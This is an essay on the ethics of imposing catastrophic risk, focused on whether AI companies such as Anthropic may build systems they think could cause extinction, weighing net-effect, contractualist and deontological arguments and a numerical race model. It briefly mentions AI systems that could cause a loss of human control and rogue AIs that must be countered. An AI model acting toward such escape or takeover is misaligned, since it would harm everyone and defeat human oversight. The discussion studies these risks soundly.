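# When is it permissible to risk a catastrophe in order to make it less likely?

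## What it means to risk a catastrophe in order to make it less likely

Some people build or keep a technology that they believe could kill millions of people, or everyone, and argue that the danger would be greater if they abstained. Scientists on the atomic bomb project reasoned this way, and so do defenders of nuclear deterrence and some virologists who make dangerous viruses more dangerous to study them. In the 2020s, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence have become the most disputed case. Philosophers discuss such choices under the ethics of risk, a young subject. Moral philosophers long confined themselves to acts with known outcomes and left uncertainty to decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

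In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the ablest humans. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes his clarification that he considers the risk from present models low and fears what they may lead to. Coxon said his former colleagues carry on because they expect nobody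 else to act responsibly and conclude that they must do the work themselves despite the risk. This is a critic's summary, but it is close to what the company's defenders argue. The episode raises the question of whether someone who holds Hubinger's estimate may go on building AI, and if so, on what conditions.

### Two justifications

A person can defend a dangerous act by pointing to its benefits. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. You decline, because saving five minutes is far too small a benefit to justify that risk.

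Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver with the head of an AI company who is about to release a new model. He gives three reasons why the company should show more restraint than the driver. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, eight billion lives are at stake rather than four, and the driver, unlike the company, asks the people he puts at risk. One can dispute the second reason, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than the driver's five minutes, so much depends on how the benefits grow relative to the possible harm.

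In another version of the case, a runaway truck is behind the taxi. The driver judges that if he waits at the bridge, there is a 5 percent chance the truck will kill everyone in the car, whereas the jump has a 1 percent chance of killing them. The five minutes no longer matter. He wants to jump because he thinks jumping is safer, and if he is right about the truck, his passengers have good reason to agree.

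According to the net-effect justification, a dangerous act is permissible because the total risk of catastrophe is lower with it than without it. This requires that *A* < *B*, where *A* is the probability of catastrophe if the agent acts and *B*, the counterfactual risk, is the probability if the agent abstains and everyone else reacts as they would. Both probabilities include risk from every source. A company that estimates only the risk from its own product has not estimated *A*, because its rivals may keep building too.

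AI companies also cite benefits, such as cures and economic growth, but these are a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction, because the choice recurs and the risk accumulates. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the situation to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million. Häggström gives a similar warning about the 2 percent risk of extinction that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept from AI development as a whole. If developers accepted that risk for each new model instead, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

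The LessWrong essay allows two exceptions. The first is when the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent world tyranny. The second, the net-effect justification, is when the act convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction. A commenter below the essay explains that the roulette argument doesn't rule out this second exception because a laboratory that succeeds in making AI safe might bring about a world in which nobody has to take that risk again. Whether any laboratory can do that is a factual question, but the form of the argument is sound. It also appeals to what the people in danger care about, since someone who would gladly do without a new medicine still has a reason to want a lower chance of being killed. The rest of the discussion therefore concerns this justification.

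### The problem of imposing risk

The passengers in the runaway truck can answer the driver, but a company that builds dangerous AI imposes risk on billions of people who cannot answer it. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to. It raises questions that calculating probabilities cannot settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a brick down at someone in the street with throwing one off a roof without checking whether anyone is below. These acts differ morally, and not only because the odds of hitting someone differ.

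Nobody could live under the simplest rule, which would ban imposing any risk on people without their consent. If my right to life meant that you may do nothing that raises my chance of dying, I could forbid you to drive in my town, and you could do the same to me. Häggström runs into the same problem when he tries to extend informed consent from medicine to large engineering projects. Giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit the projects, while any weaker requirement would expose some people to risks they never agreed to. He concludes that individual consent is the wrong model for AI and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

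Cost-benefit analysis is workable, but it ignores who bears the risk. Suppose a planner must either expose one person to a 90 percent chance of death or expose each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a planner who minimizes expected deaths must endanger the one person. Such a planner also cannot take special care to avoid disasters. A one-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths counts as half as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of a single death, although many people would think it reasonable to fear the larger accident more.

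There should be a line between banning risky acts outright and judging them by calculation, but Robert Nozick showed in 1974 how hard it is to draw. If harming someone violates his rights, we still need to know how small a chance of that harm also violates them. Nozick pointed out that the natural answer, a threshold below which any risk is permissible, doesn't match how believers in rights treat certain harms. In their tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights, so it would be odd for them to excuse small probabilities of harm but not small thefts. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, attributes the difficulty more to the concept of risk than to the concept of rights. He distinguishes risk as the probability of harm from risk as how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur.

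Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, instead proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a fair exchange can override it. You may expose me to the danger of your driving because I may expose you to the danger of mine, and we both gain from being able to drive. More generally, one may impose a risk on a person if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) adds a practical method that begins by sorting people into three overlapping roles: those at risk, those who benefit and those who decide. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations, such as a factory owner who decides and profits while the neighbors breathe the fumes. The staff of an AI company are an unusual case, because they decide and profit but would also die in the catastrophe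 they fear. Everyone else is at risk and may benefit, but does not decide.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists approach the problem through justification to each person. Following T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an act is right if one can justify it to everyone, and they compare people's complaints one by one without adding them up, so that no number of mild headaches outweighs one death. They disagree about which complaints to compare when the outcome is uncertain. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine, and there are three to choose from:

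- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one leg of each.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health and fails for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name.

Frick judges by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). If full health counts as 10, life with a paralyzed leg as 8 and death as 0, each child can expect 8 from Vaccine 1 and 9.99 from Vaccine 2. Vaccine 2 is therefore in every child's interest, and we can say so to each of them whatever happens. Vaccine 3 is the worst choice because it offers the named children nothing. In his early work, Scanlon judged by people's losses afterwards (*ex post*). About a thousand children will die if we choose Vaccine 2, and each of them has a more serious complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, so on this view we ought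 to choose Vaccine 1.

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass would disfigure each hostage and reduce the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one, so the expected value for each is about 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. If you judge by each hostage's prospects, you should then let him kill the one. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

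Others find fault with both sides. Tomi Francis objects that judging beforehand gives too much priority to identifiable victims, and that judging afterwards fails to respect people as separate individuals. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

### Why extinction is different

All these accounts were developed for risks such as cars, factories and vaccines, where most people survive the worst case. They apply poorly to extinction, because nobody can opt out, collect compensation or try again.

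Nozick relied partly on compensation, arguing that some risky acts are permissible if those who take the risks compensate the people they harm. After an extinction, no one could be compensated. Hansson's exchange of risks requires reciprocity, but a farmer in Kenya can't impose a comparable danger on an AI company in San Francisco, and she can't avoid the danger it imposes on her. Still, if the company really does lower the total risk, she gains from its work. The net-effect justification would then meet Hansson's requirement that the arrangement benefit her, but it would still have to be shown that the arrangement is part of an equitable system.

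Adding a fourth vaccine to Frick's list shows the problem for contractualists. This vaccine has a 99.9 percent chance of curing all million children and a 0.1 percent chance of failing for all of them at once. Each child's prospects are the same as with Vaccine 2, and the expected number of deaths is again a thousand, so neither Frick nor a planner who counts expected deaths can distinguish between the two. Contractualists who judge by the losses people end up suffering also have difficulty, because they objected to Vaccine 2 on the grounds that some children would almost certainly die. With the fourth vaccine, most likely no child will die, but if any do, all of them will. If the group at risk were the whole of humanity, the person who owed the victims a justification would die too.

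Being able to try again matters because engineers learn much of what they know about safety from accidents. Carmakers tested airbags with dummies of many sizes before introducing them widely around 1990, but the airbags still injured many people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the crashes and improved the design. No one could do the same after a technology killed everyone.

The philosopher Hans Jonas held that humanity's existence must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). Taken literally, this rule is too strict. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster. The rule also gives no clear guidance to someone who believes that humanity is already at stake. If the counterfactual risk is high, humanity remains in danger even if she abstains. If she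 still refuses to act, she must be following a rule about her own conduct.

### Constraints and lesser evils

A deontological constraint, or deontological bar, is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it once seems to give better results. Under a constraint against killing the innocent, I may not kill one innocent person to stop someone else from killing two. The matching rule for AI would be that nobody may build what they believe has a substantial chance of killing everyone, whatever others are doing. A known weakness of constraints on risk is that they need a cutoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a prohibition on killing should cover acts with a large risk of death but cannot cover every act with a minuscule one. Setting the cutoff seems to require probabilities and benefits, which deontological theories do not themselves supply. Hubinger's figure for the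 chance of extinction, above 10 percent, is large by any ordinary standard, but it is for AI in general, not for Anthropic's share of the danger.

This objection does not depend on whether AI is that dangerous. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own or threaten humanity's existence. He still condemns people who keep building AI while saying they believe it poses such a threat.

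Defenders of the net-effect justification can fairly reply that a constraint usually protects one person from being sacrificed for others, whereas here the people in danger and the people protected are the same. If *A* really is below *B*, acting raises everyone's chance of survival, and an agent who refuses keeps a clear conscience but leaves everyone else in more danger. But being right about the odds does not give a person the authority to act on them. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against his will wrongs him even if the operation improves his chances. The experts who calculated the odds may also be wrong, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for non-experts this possibility may be the dominant part of the risk. A firm rule protects them against that error, including the error of an agent who wants to build the thing anyway and wrongly concludes that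 *A* is below *B*.

Many who accept constraints also accept that enough can be at stake to override them. They then speak of a lesser-evil justification, which is permission to do what is normally wrong because it prevents something much worse. The standard example is a fire crew that destroys a house to make a firebreak and saves the town. Three tests usually apply:

- Necessity: the greater evil will probably come about unless someone acts, and this act can be expected to prevent it.
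- Proportion: the evil prevented is much greater than the evil done.
- No safer alternative: no less harmful course would achieve the same.

These tests demand more than *A* < *B*. An agent who lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 has a net-effect justification, since on a simple count of expected deaths this saves 80 million lives. It is less clear that the agent passes the test of proportion, because the agent helps create the remaining 9 percent and an error of one point in either estimate would cancel the gain. The agent must also search for alternatives. Coxon wrote that an attempt to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought an agreement between companies to slow down had become more feasible. Newport considers the safer course obvious: stop making one narrow class of system more powerful,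 the agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. He thinks this would cost the companies almost no revenue. If either man is right, the justification fails even for a company that is safer than all its rivals.

### Three conditions and four jobs

In the dispute over AI companies, a proposed middle position between prohibition and unrestricted development would let a company build what it considers a possible cause of extinction if it met three conditions. The company would have to warn the public plainly and prominently. It would have to lobby for a joint halt that binds all serious developers by law or by agreement. It would also have to bind itself not to advance or release frontier capabilities, those at or near the highest level anyone has reached. Part of the argument about such promises arose from Anthropic's history. *What could be more topical on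 the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier, and later released models that did.

A company that meets such conditions seems to behave better than one that does not. Explaining why requires knowing what a condition is supposed to achieve, and there are at least four possibilities.

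A condition might lower the risk itself. For example, a promise not to release the most capable models could slow the race, and a warning could lead voters to demand safeguards. In these cases the condition changes *A*, and we can judge it by its effects alone.

Häggström lists several explanations for why AI companies press on, including the belief that it is important for humanity that they build advanced AI first, a culture of confidence, and ordinary market incentives. All of these lead companies to build, so outsiders cannot infer a company's motive from what it builds. Sacrifices that a firm seeking only profit would avoid are better evidence, and they might show that the company is sincere. Sincerity does not make the company's estimate of the risk correct, but outsiders who cannot check the estimate have more reason to trust it if the company does not gain by distorting it.

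A condition might make the agent answerable to the people it puts at risk. In Hansson's terms, it would give them some part in the decision. A public that does not know about a danger cannot consent to it, refuse it or vote on it, so warnings have value even when they change nobody's mind. Answerability also requires that the public can act on the warning and that doing so can change what the company does.

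Finally, a condition might show that the agent is looking for a safer alternative, which bears on the third test of a lesser-evil justification. If a company says that a joint halt would be best but is politically unachievable, its own lobbying helps determine whether a halt is achievable.

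## The AI company that believes it is safer than its rivals

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will carry on with or without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. The colleague admits that he wants George there partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

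Someone who counts only results will tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought that utilitarians reach this answer far too easily, and he doubted it was right. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. George has built his life partly around his convictions, and Williams considered it absurd to demand that he drop them whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results.

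The colleague relies on replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the act if the agent did not. In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover accepted that this is sometimes a good excuse, but he also showed how members of a group can use it to escape blame for harm they do together. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. Later the bandits develop scruples, and each instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even if no victim could perceive that fraction.

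An AI company might argue that its own share of the danger is small, but Glover's bandit example shows what is wrong with that argument. The colleague's argument is harder to answer, because he claims that George's presence would reduce the total harm. Anthropic's defenders usually rely on this net-effect justification.

### The case for a place at the frontier

In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives a further reason: the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and it is hard to make progress on them without access to such systems.

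Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, gave a fuller version to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, and he said that the risk cannot become really low unless governments play an important part. But he believes that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier.

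Research is the clearest case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, mentions alignment research that a company does on frontier models and shares with everyone, and demonstrations of alarming behavior in those models.

Karnofsky's model for changing an industry's norms comes from farming. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and even ten protesters made for bad publicity, whereas advocates would have had to fight over every line of a new law. Karnofsky thinks companies have kept perhaps half of these pledges or more. In AI, he wants someone to work out which safeguards reduce the risk without making a company fall behind, so that its rivals will adopt them too. This is a sensible plan for such safeguards, but it offers much less hope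 for those that would put a company at a disadvantage, especially slowing down, which would set it back the most.

The third reason is political influence. Defenders on LessWrong argue that a leading company can push for regulation in a way an outsider cannot. Critics there reply that Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and then gave it only lukewarm support.

All of this depends on what rivals would do if the company left. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, describes researchers who expect a catastrophe but think they "might as well keep going" because they believe others would continue if they quit. He calls this a collective action problem and wants the rest of humanity to solve it for the industry.

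Karnofsky told Wiblin that he finds this picture baffling. He would accept it for littering, where everyone gains if people who think alike all stop. But he believes that too many AI developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic dropped out, those developers would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He would welcome the slowdown, but thinks the overall effect would be bad.

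In 2025 a LessWrong commenter gave a very different estimate, that the rest of the world might need five to ten more years to reach the same point if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. The commenter cited OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Plenty of people had experimented with the idea, but everyone poured money into it only after OpenAI demonstrated it. Another commenter added that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people whose approach was unpopular until it worked, so the field might have taken a different course if a few of them had retired early.

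These estimates are compatible, because Karnofsky imagines worried people leaving and the commenter imagines three entire companies closing. But the o1 example is evidence against treating the pace of the race as fixed. If leading companies show others what to build, their work is part of what makes their rivals dangerous, and a leader that asks what would happen without it must also ask how fast its rivals would have moved without its example.

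### A worked example

In 2025 another LessWrong commenter put the company's argument into numbers. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks the risk of doom is 15 percent if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work) and 30 percent if another company does. At first sight, Anthropic can halve the risk by building AGI itself.

But Anthropic can only decide to compete, not to be first, and competing may speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety. For illustration, we can also assume that Anthropic has a 25 percent chance of being first and that the faster race adds 3 percentage points of risk, whoever wins. The risk is then 18 percent if Anthropic wins and 33 percent if a rival does.

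- Risk if Anthropic takes part: 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 33% = 29.25%
- Risk if Anthropic abstains: 30%

The 15-point gap has shrunk to a gain of 0.75 points. In general, taking part lowers the risk only if *p* × *g* is greater than *r*, where *p* is the company's chance of being first, *g* is the gap between its risk and its rivals', and *r* is the extra risk from the faster race. With a 25 percent chance and a 15-point gap, the product is 3.75 points, so a race effect of that size cancels the gain. Small changes to the other figures do the same:

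| Chance of being first | Risk if Anthropic / a rival is first, before the race effect | Extra risk from the race | Total risk if Anthropic takes part | Compared with abstaining (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% / 30% | 3 points | 29.25% | 0.75 points lower |
| 25% | 15% / 30% | 3.75 points | 30% | No difference |
| 20% | 15% / 30% | 3 points | 30% | No difference |
| 25% | 20% / 30% | 3 points | 30.5% | 0.5 points higher |
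| 40% | 15% / 30% | 3 points | 27% | 3 points lower |

A gain of 0.75 points would still mean 60 million fewer expected deaths, but nobody can estimate any of these inputs to within a few points.

The calculation also assumes that only the winner builds AGI. A critic on LessWrong objected that other companies would by default still build it after Anthropic had done so. Suppose Anthropic's system has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and a rival's has a 30 percent chance, independently, and that both companies finish. The chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5 percent, so the total risk is 40.5 percent whichever company finishes first. If Anthropic had stayed out, the risk would have been 30 percent, so on these assumptions its entry increases the danger even though its system is safer than its rival's.

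The commenter who proposed the figures agreed that the net effect is not the difference between them. The commenter explained that defenders don't expect the first company to keep a monopoly, but some think it may have a large influence on what people first use the technology for and on the rules that develop around it. Karnofsky makes the related point that several responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. The 15 percent figure therefore has to cover the whole period after Anthropic wins, including the systems its rivals build later. It holds only if Anthropic can make those systems safer, which is a much bolder claim than that its own model is safer.

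The example is also unfair to the company because it credits the company only for winning. Most of what Karnofsky describes would help even if a rival came first. If Anthropic's research and example made every rival 2 points safer, the total risk would be 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 31%, or 27.75 percent, and the gain would triple to 2.25 points. So the case for the company may depend less on whether it comes first than on whether others copy it. But the comparison should also include what the company's staff would do elsewhere. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that this exercise can mislead if it leaves that out.

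### Why every company can reach the same answer

The people who make these estimates have a stake in the result. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders, acknowledged to Wiblin that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. Many employees hold shares in the company. When Carlsmith announced that he was joining, a commenter objected that someone whose judgment might bear on whether further training is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by calling it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had very little effect on their judgment, and that their social circle, high-status job and reluctance to hurt people's feelings had more effect. This account is probably honest, and it makes the problem worse, because it is harder to give up friends and status than to give away shares.

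A company can be misled by self-interest without being dishonest. Suppose four companies each have a 25 percent chance of being first, and each believes that its own risk is 15 percent and everyone else's is 30 percent. At most one of them can be right. If they are all equally dangerous, at 30 percent, then each raises the risk by 3 percentage points by taking part, while believing that it lowers the risk by 0.75. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but its estimate of its own risk is wrong, and that is the figure it is worst placed to judge.

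The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether the step is good. Suppose the step is harmful, and each of five people has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the chance that somebody acts is about 67 percent. Whoever acts will usually be the person who most overestimated the step's value. The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of the whole group instead of trusting their own estimates.

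The industry's history fits this pattern. One LessWrong commenter points out that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started their companies in large part because they worried that someone else would reach AGI first. Each attempt to make the race safer added another competitor. The curse applies less clearly to a company that is already one of many, because its restraint would no longer prevent the harm. Still, anyone who knows about the curse should want a large margin before acting on a favorable estimate, and the company in the worked example doesn't have one.

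### Pace and Nanda on the doomsday machine

Even a reliable estimate would not settle whether a company may act on it. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about this there in 2025. Nanda argued only that some plans of this type are permissible, such as becoming a prominent company and using the influence to win good norms and regulation. He did not try to justify Anthropic's conduct. Pace held that every company in the race was violating a basic deontological bar.

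Pace agrees that consequences matter in the end, but he wants firm rules because people cannot foresee all the consequences of their actions. He thinks the state should prosecute even someone who kills one person to stop an assassin from killing two. He also imagines looking back on a civilization that raced to its own destruction and asking where it should have drawn the line. He says the most natural place is at building the extinction machine and competing to be first.

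Nanda replied that this only shifts the dispute to which rule has the better consequences. He accepts the rule against murder for reasons that he thinks are missing here. Society broadly agrees on that rule, everyone benefits from it, and people who aren't murdered stay alive. If Anthropic stops, however, someone else may build the machine and everyone may die anyway. He proposed an exception for cases where there is a realistic chance that the disaster will happen regardless. It would let you act, even if doing so creates some risk of its own, when you believe you can make the disaster less likely after allowing for your own biases. His example was governments that gave as many people as possible a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine before giving anyone a second, which may have made it easier for resistant strains to spread. But if one company could remove the danger simply by stopping, he would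 call it highly reckless to go on.

Pace answered that other people's plans don't change what you may do. If several people are out to murder Bob, you may not join in with a method that is slightly less likely to work. The example isn't quite fair to Nanda, because a murderer wants Bob dead, whereas Anthropic wants everyone to live. And if your clumsy attempt made the skilled killers stand down, Bob might well be better off. But in Pace's example they keep trying, so your attempt adds to the danger Bob is in. The worked example was decided on the same grounds, since a safer company protects people only if it replaces more dangerous ones or changes what they do.

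Pace also attacked the assumption that someone will build AGI whatever happens. He compared it to a general who says that war is inevitable and that only its length and death toll are undecided. Such a general will never hold himself responsible for starting the war. Pace argued that governments could ban training runs above a certain size, so a company that treats AGI as certain has ruled out the outcome that would make the counterfactual risk low. Nanda answered that he did not think catastrophe was inevitable, and that reducing the risk was worth so much because the outcome was still open.

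Nanda is right that a rule based on human fallibility needs evidence that people are fallible in the relevant way. Pace has good evidence of this for companies that estimate their own safety. But that evidence matters most when the expected gain is small. Suppose a rival was about to release a system with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and a company could prevent the release by building one with a 5 percent chance. No plausible bias would explain a gap that large. Pace allows that all rules have exceptions, and it would be hard to deny that this was one.

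Near the end, Pace described two companies that he would call morally murky rather than evil. Between them, they would meet the three conditions of warning, lobbying and self-restraint. One would loudly announce that it was building a potential doomsday machine and ask everyone to shut down its whole industry. The other would stay behind the frontier, have its employees promise not to release frontier capabilities elsewhere, and use its position to make the public understand the danger. Nanda concluded that he and Pace now agreed in principle and disagreed only about matters of degree.

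Others in the thread thought he had misunderstood. One explained that a public plea to be shut down is more like a request for consent than evidence of good results. If society hears the plea and does nothing, that is something like an answer. Nanda thought this reasonable but doubted that governments' actions reflect what an informed public wants. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter predicted that people around the world would riot if they understood what the companies were doing. A skeptic asked why nobody had rioted against the makers of nuclear weapons. The commenter's prediction is only a guess, but the lack of riots over nuclear weapons doesn't show that people accepted the risk, since many knew little about it.

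### Norms that no longer function

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to work out where deontological bars come from. He starts with the advice to act as if your maxim would become a general law. This explains why nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a terrible one, since there is always someone with a gun who thinks the leader is terrible. But it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because a world without armies would be better. It would be disastrous for Ukraine to do so alone.

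Alexander then considers a rule against being the first to defect from a norm that generally works. This would let Ukraine keep its army, since other countries have armies. But the rule is too weak, because it would also let him exaggerate on his blog, where there is no working norm against mild misinformation. He thinks that would be wrong even if it raised money for an excellent charity. His final version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except when a norm has broken down in a way that would leave you cooperating while your enemy defects. The exception covers Ukraine but not a blogger, since other bloggers' falsehoods aren't aimed at him and don't doom him to lose if he stays honest.

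Alexander finds the norm against supporting AI companies thoroughly broken, since tens of thousands of people work for them and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars. He also sees no group of people holding back whom supporters of the most responsible company would betray. He concludes that these supporters are not violating a bar. But he notices that the same reasoning would let someone work as a concentration-camp guard if he expected to be only 90 percent as brutal as the average guard. Alexander thinks that to rule this out, you would have to act as if everyone followed your rule even though you know they don't, and then Ukraine would have to disarm after all.

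He may have conceded too much. His final rule excuses breaching a broken norm only for those who would otherwise lose to an enemy who defects against them. A man who turns down the guard's job loses nothing to the other guards, who are not his opponents. Read strictly, the rule forbids the man to take the job, just as it forbids Alexander to mislead his readers.

An AI company's position lies somewhere between the guard's and Ukraine's. If it abstains while its rivals race, it would lose a market to them, whereas Ukraine would lose its citizens' lives and freedom, which it has a duty to protect. To claim Ukraine's excuse, the company would have to say that it is defending everyone, including people who never asked it to and whom it also endangers. And a company that helped to break the norm can hardly excuse itself by saying the norm was already broken.

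Alexander himself points out that eager people will always find signs that a norm has stopped working. He also asks how much one must stand to lose before the exception applies. If losing 10 percent of his subscribers would not entitle him to spread misinformation, he doesn't know what percentage would, or whether any could. The same doubt arises for a company that expects to lose some, but not all, of its influence by slowing down.

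### What the agent believes

Someone replying to Alexander on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that working for an AI company violates such a prohibition only if the employee thinks the company is likely to cause great harm. On this view, a critic who thinks so may tell an employee who disagrees that they are mistaken about the facts, but should not accuse them of violating the prohibition.

The distinction is useful, but the bar would then apply to people such as Evan Hubinger, who speaks openly about the danger, and not to a colleague who has never thought about it. That would reward people for staying ignorant. The remedy is to hold people responsible for what they ought to have found out as well as for what they believe. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter gave the example of someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud. That person did not know about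 the fraud but still owes something to the customers who lost their money.

The commenter was answering Drake Thomas, who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic. Thomas had argued that taking such a job usually doesn't violate deontology, because most employees don't believe their work does the harm critics attribute to it. He agreed that many of them are guilty of something like negligence. When another critic compared AI companies unfavorably with the tobacco industry, Thomas granted that a person who shared the critic's beliefs and took a typical job at an AI company would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco employee.

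Thomas said that he does his work because he thinks it reduces existential risk on balance, but that he sees about a 25 percent chance that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world." At those odds, the work is worthwhile on average only if the harm it would do if he is wrong is less than three times the good it would do if he is right (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). Even if it is worthwhile on average, that does not give him the authority to risk other people's lives.

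### Joining anyway

In his November 2025 essay on moving to Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts both sides of the argument. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems might seek power, and he was leaving to help design Claude's character and values. He gives AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and he thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or a complete loss of human control, or play an important part in it. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and he doesn't accept that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk at present. He thinks the only viable reason for anyone to try to build it is that someone else may build it anyway. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he believes, the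 law would not allow Anthropic or its competitors to continue.

He joined all the same. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks that whether Anthropic does more good than harm does not settle what he should do. The simplest reason to avoid a harmful institution is that your work will probably strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people at companies he considers worse than Anthropic who he thinks are right to be there. On whether a worried company should stop alone in the hope that others will do the same, he largely agrees with Karnofsky. Some competitors say they will charge ahead regardless of what others do, so a decision to stop would not be part of a pattern that includes them.

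One reader found the essay incredible because it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections and the answers differently. His position is consistent, since a person can believe that a law should close every laboratory of a certain kind and also that some people should work inside one until it does. George could have told his colleague the same thing. But Carlsmith needs to show that he can do more good inside than out. The first reader suggested that he could have worked for an international treaty to restrain all the companies, and his essay does not properly answer this. Carlsmith replies in general terms that people outside the companies are not always better placed to bring about restraint, because a company can share evidence of danger and support good regulation. But he is wary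 of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would seriously damage its business.

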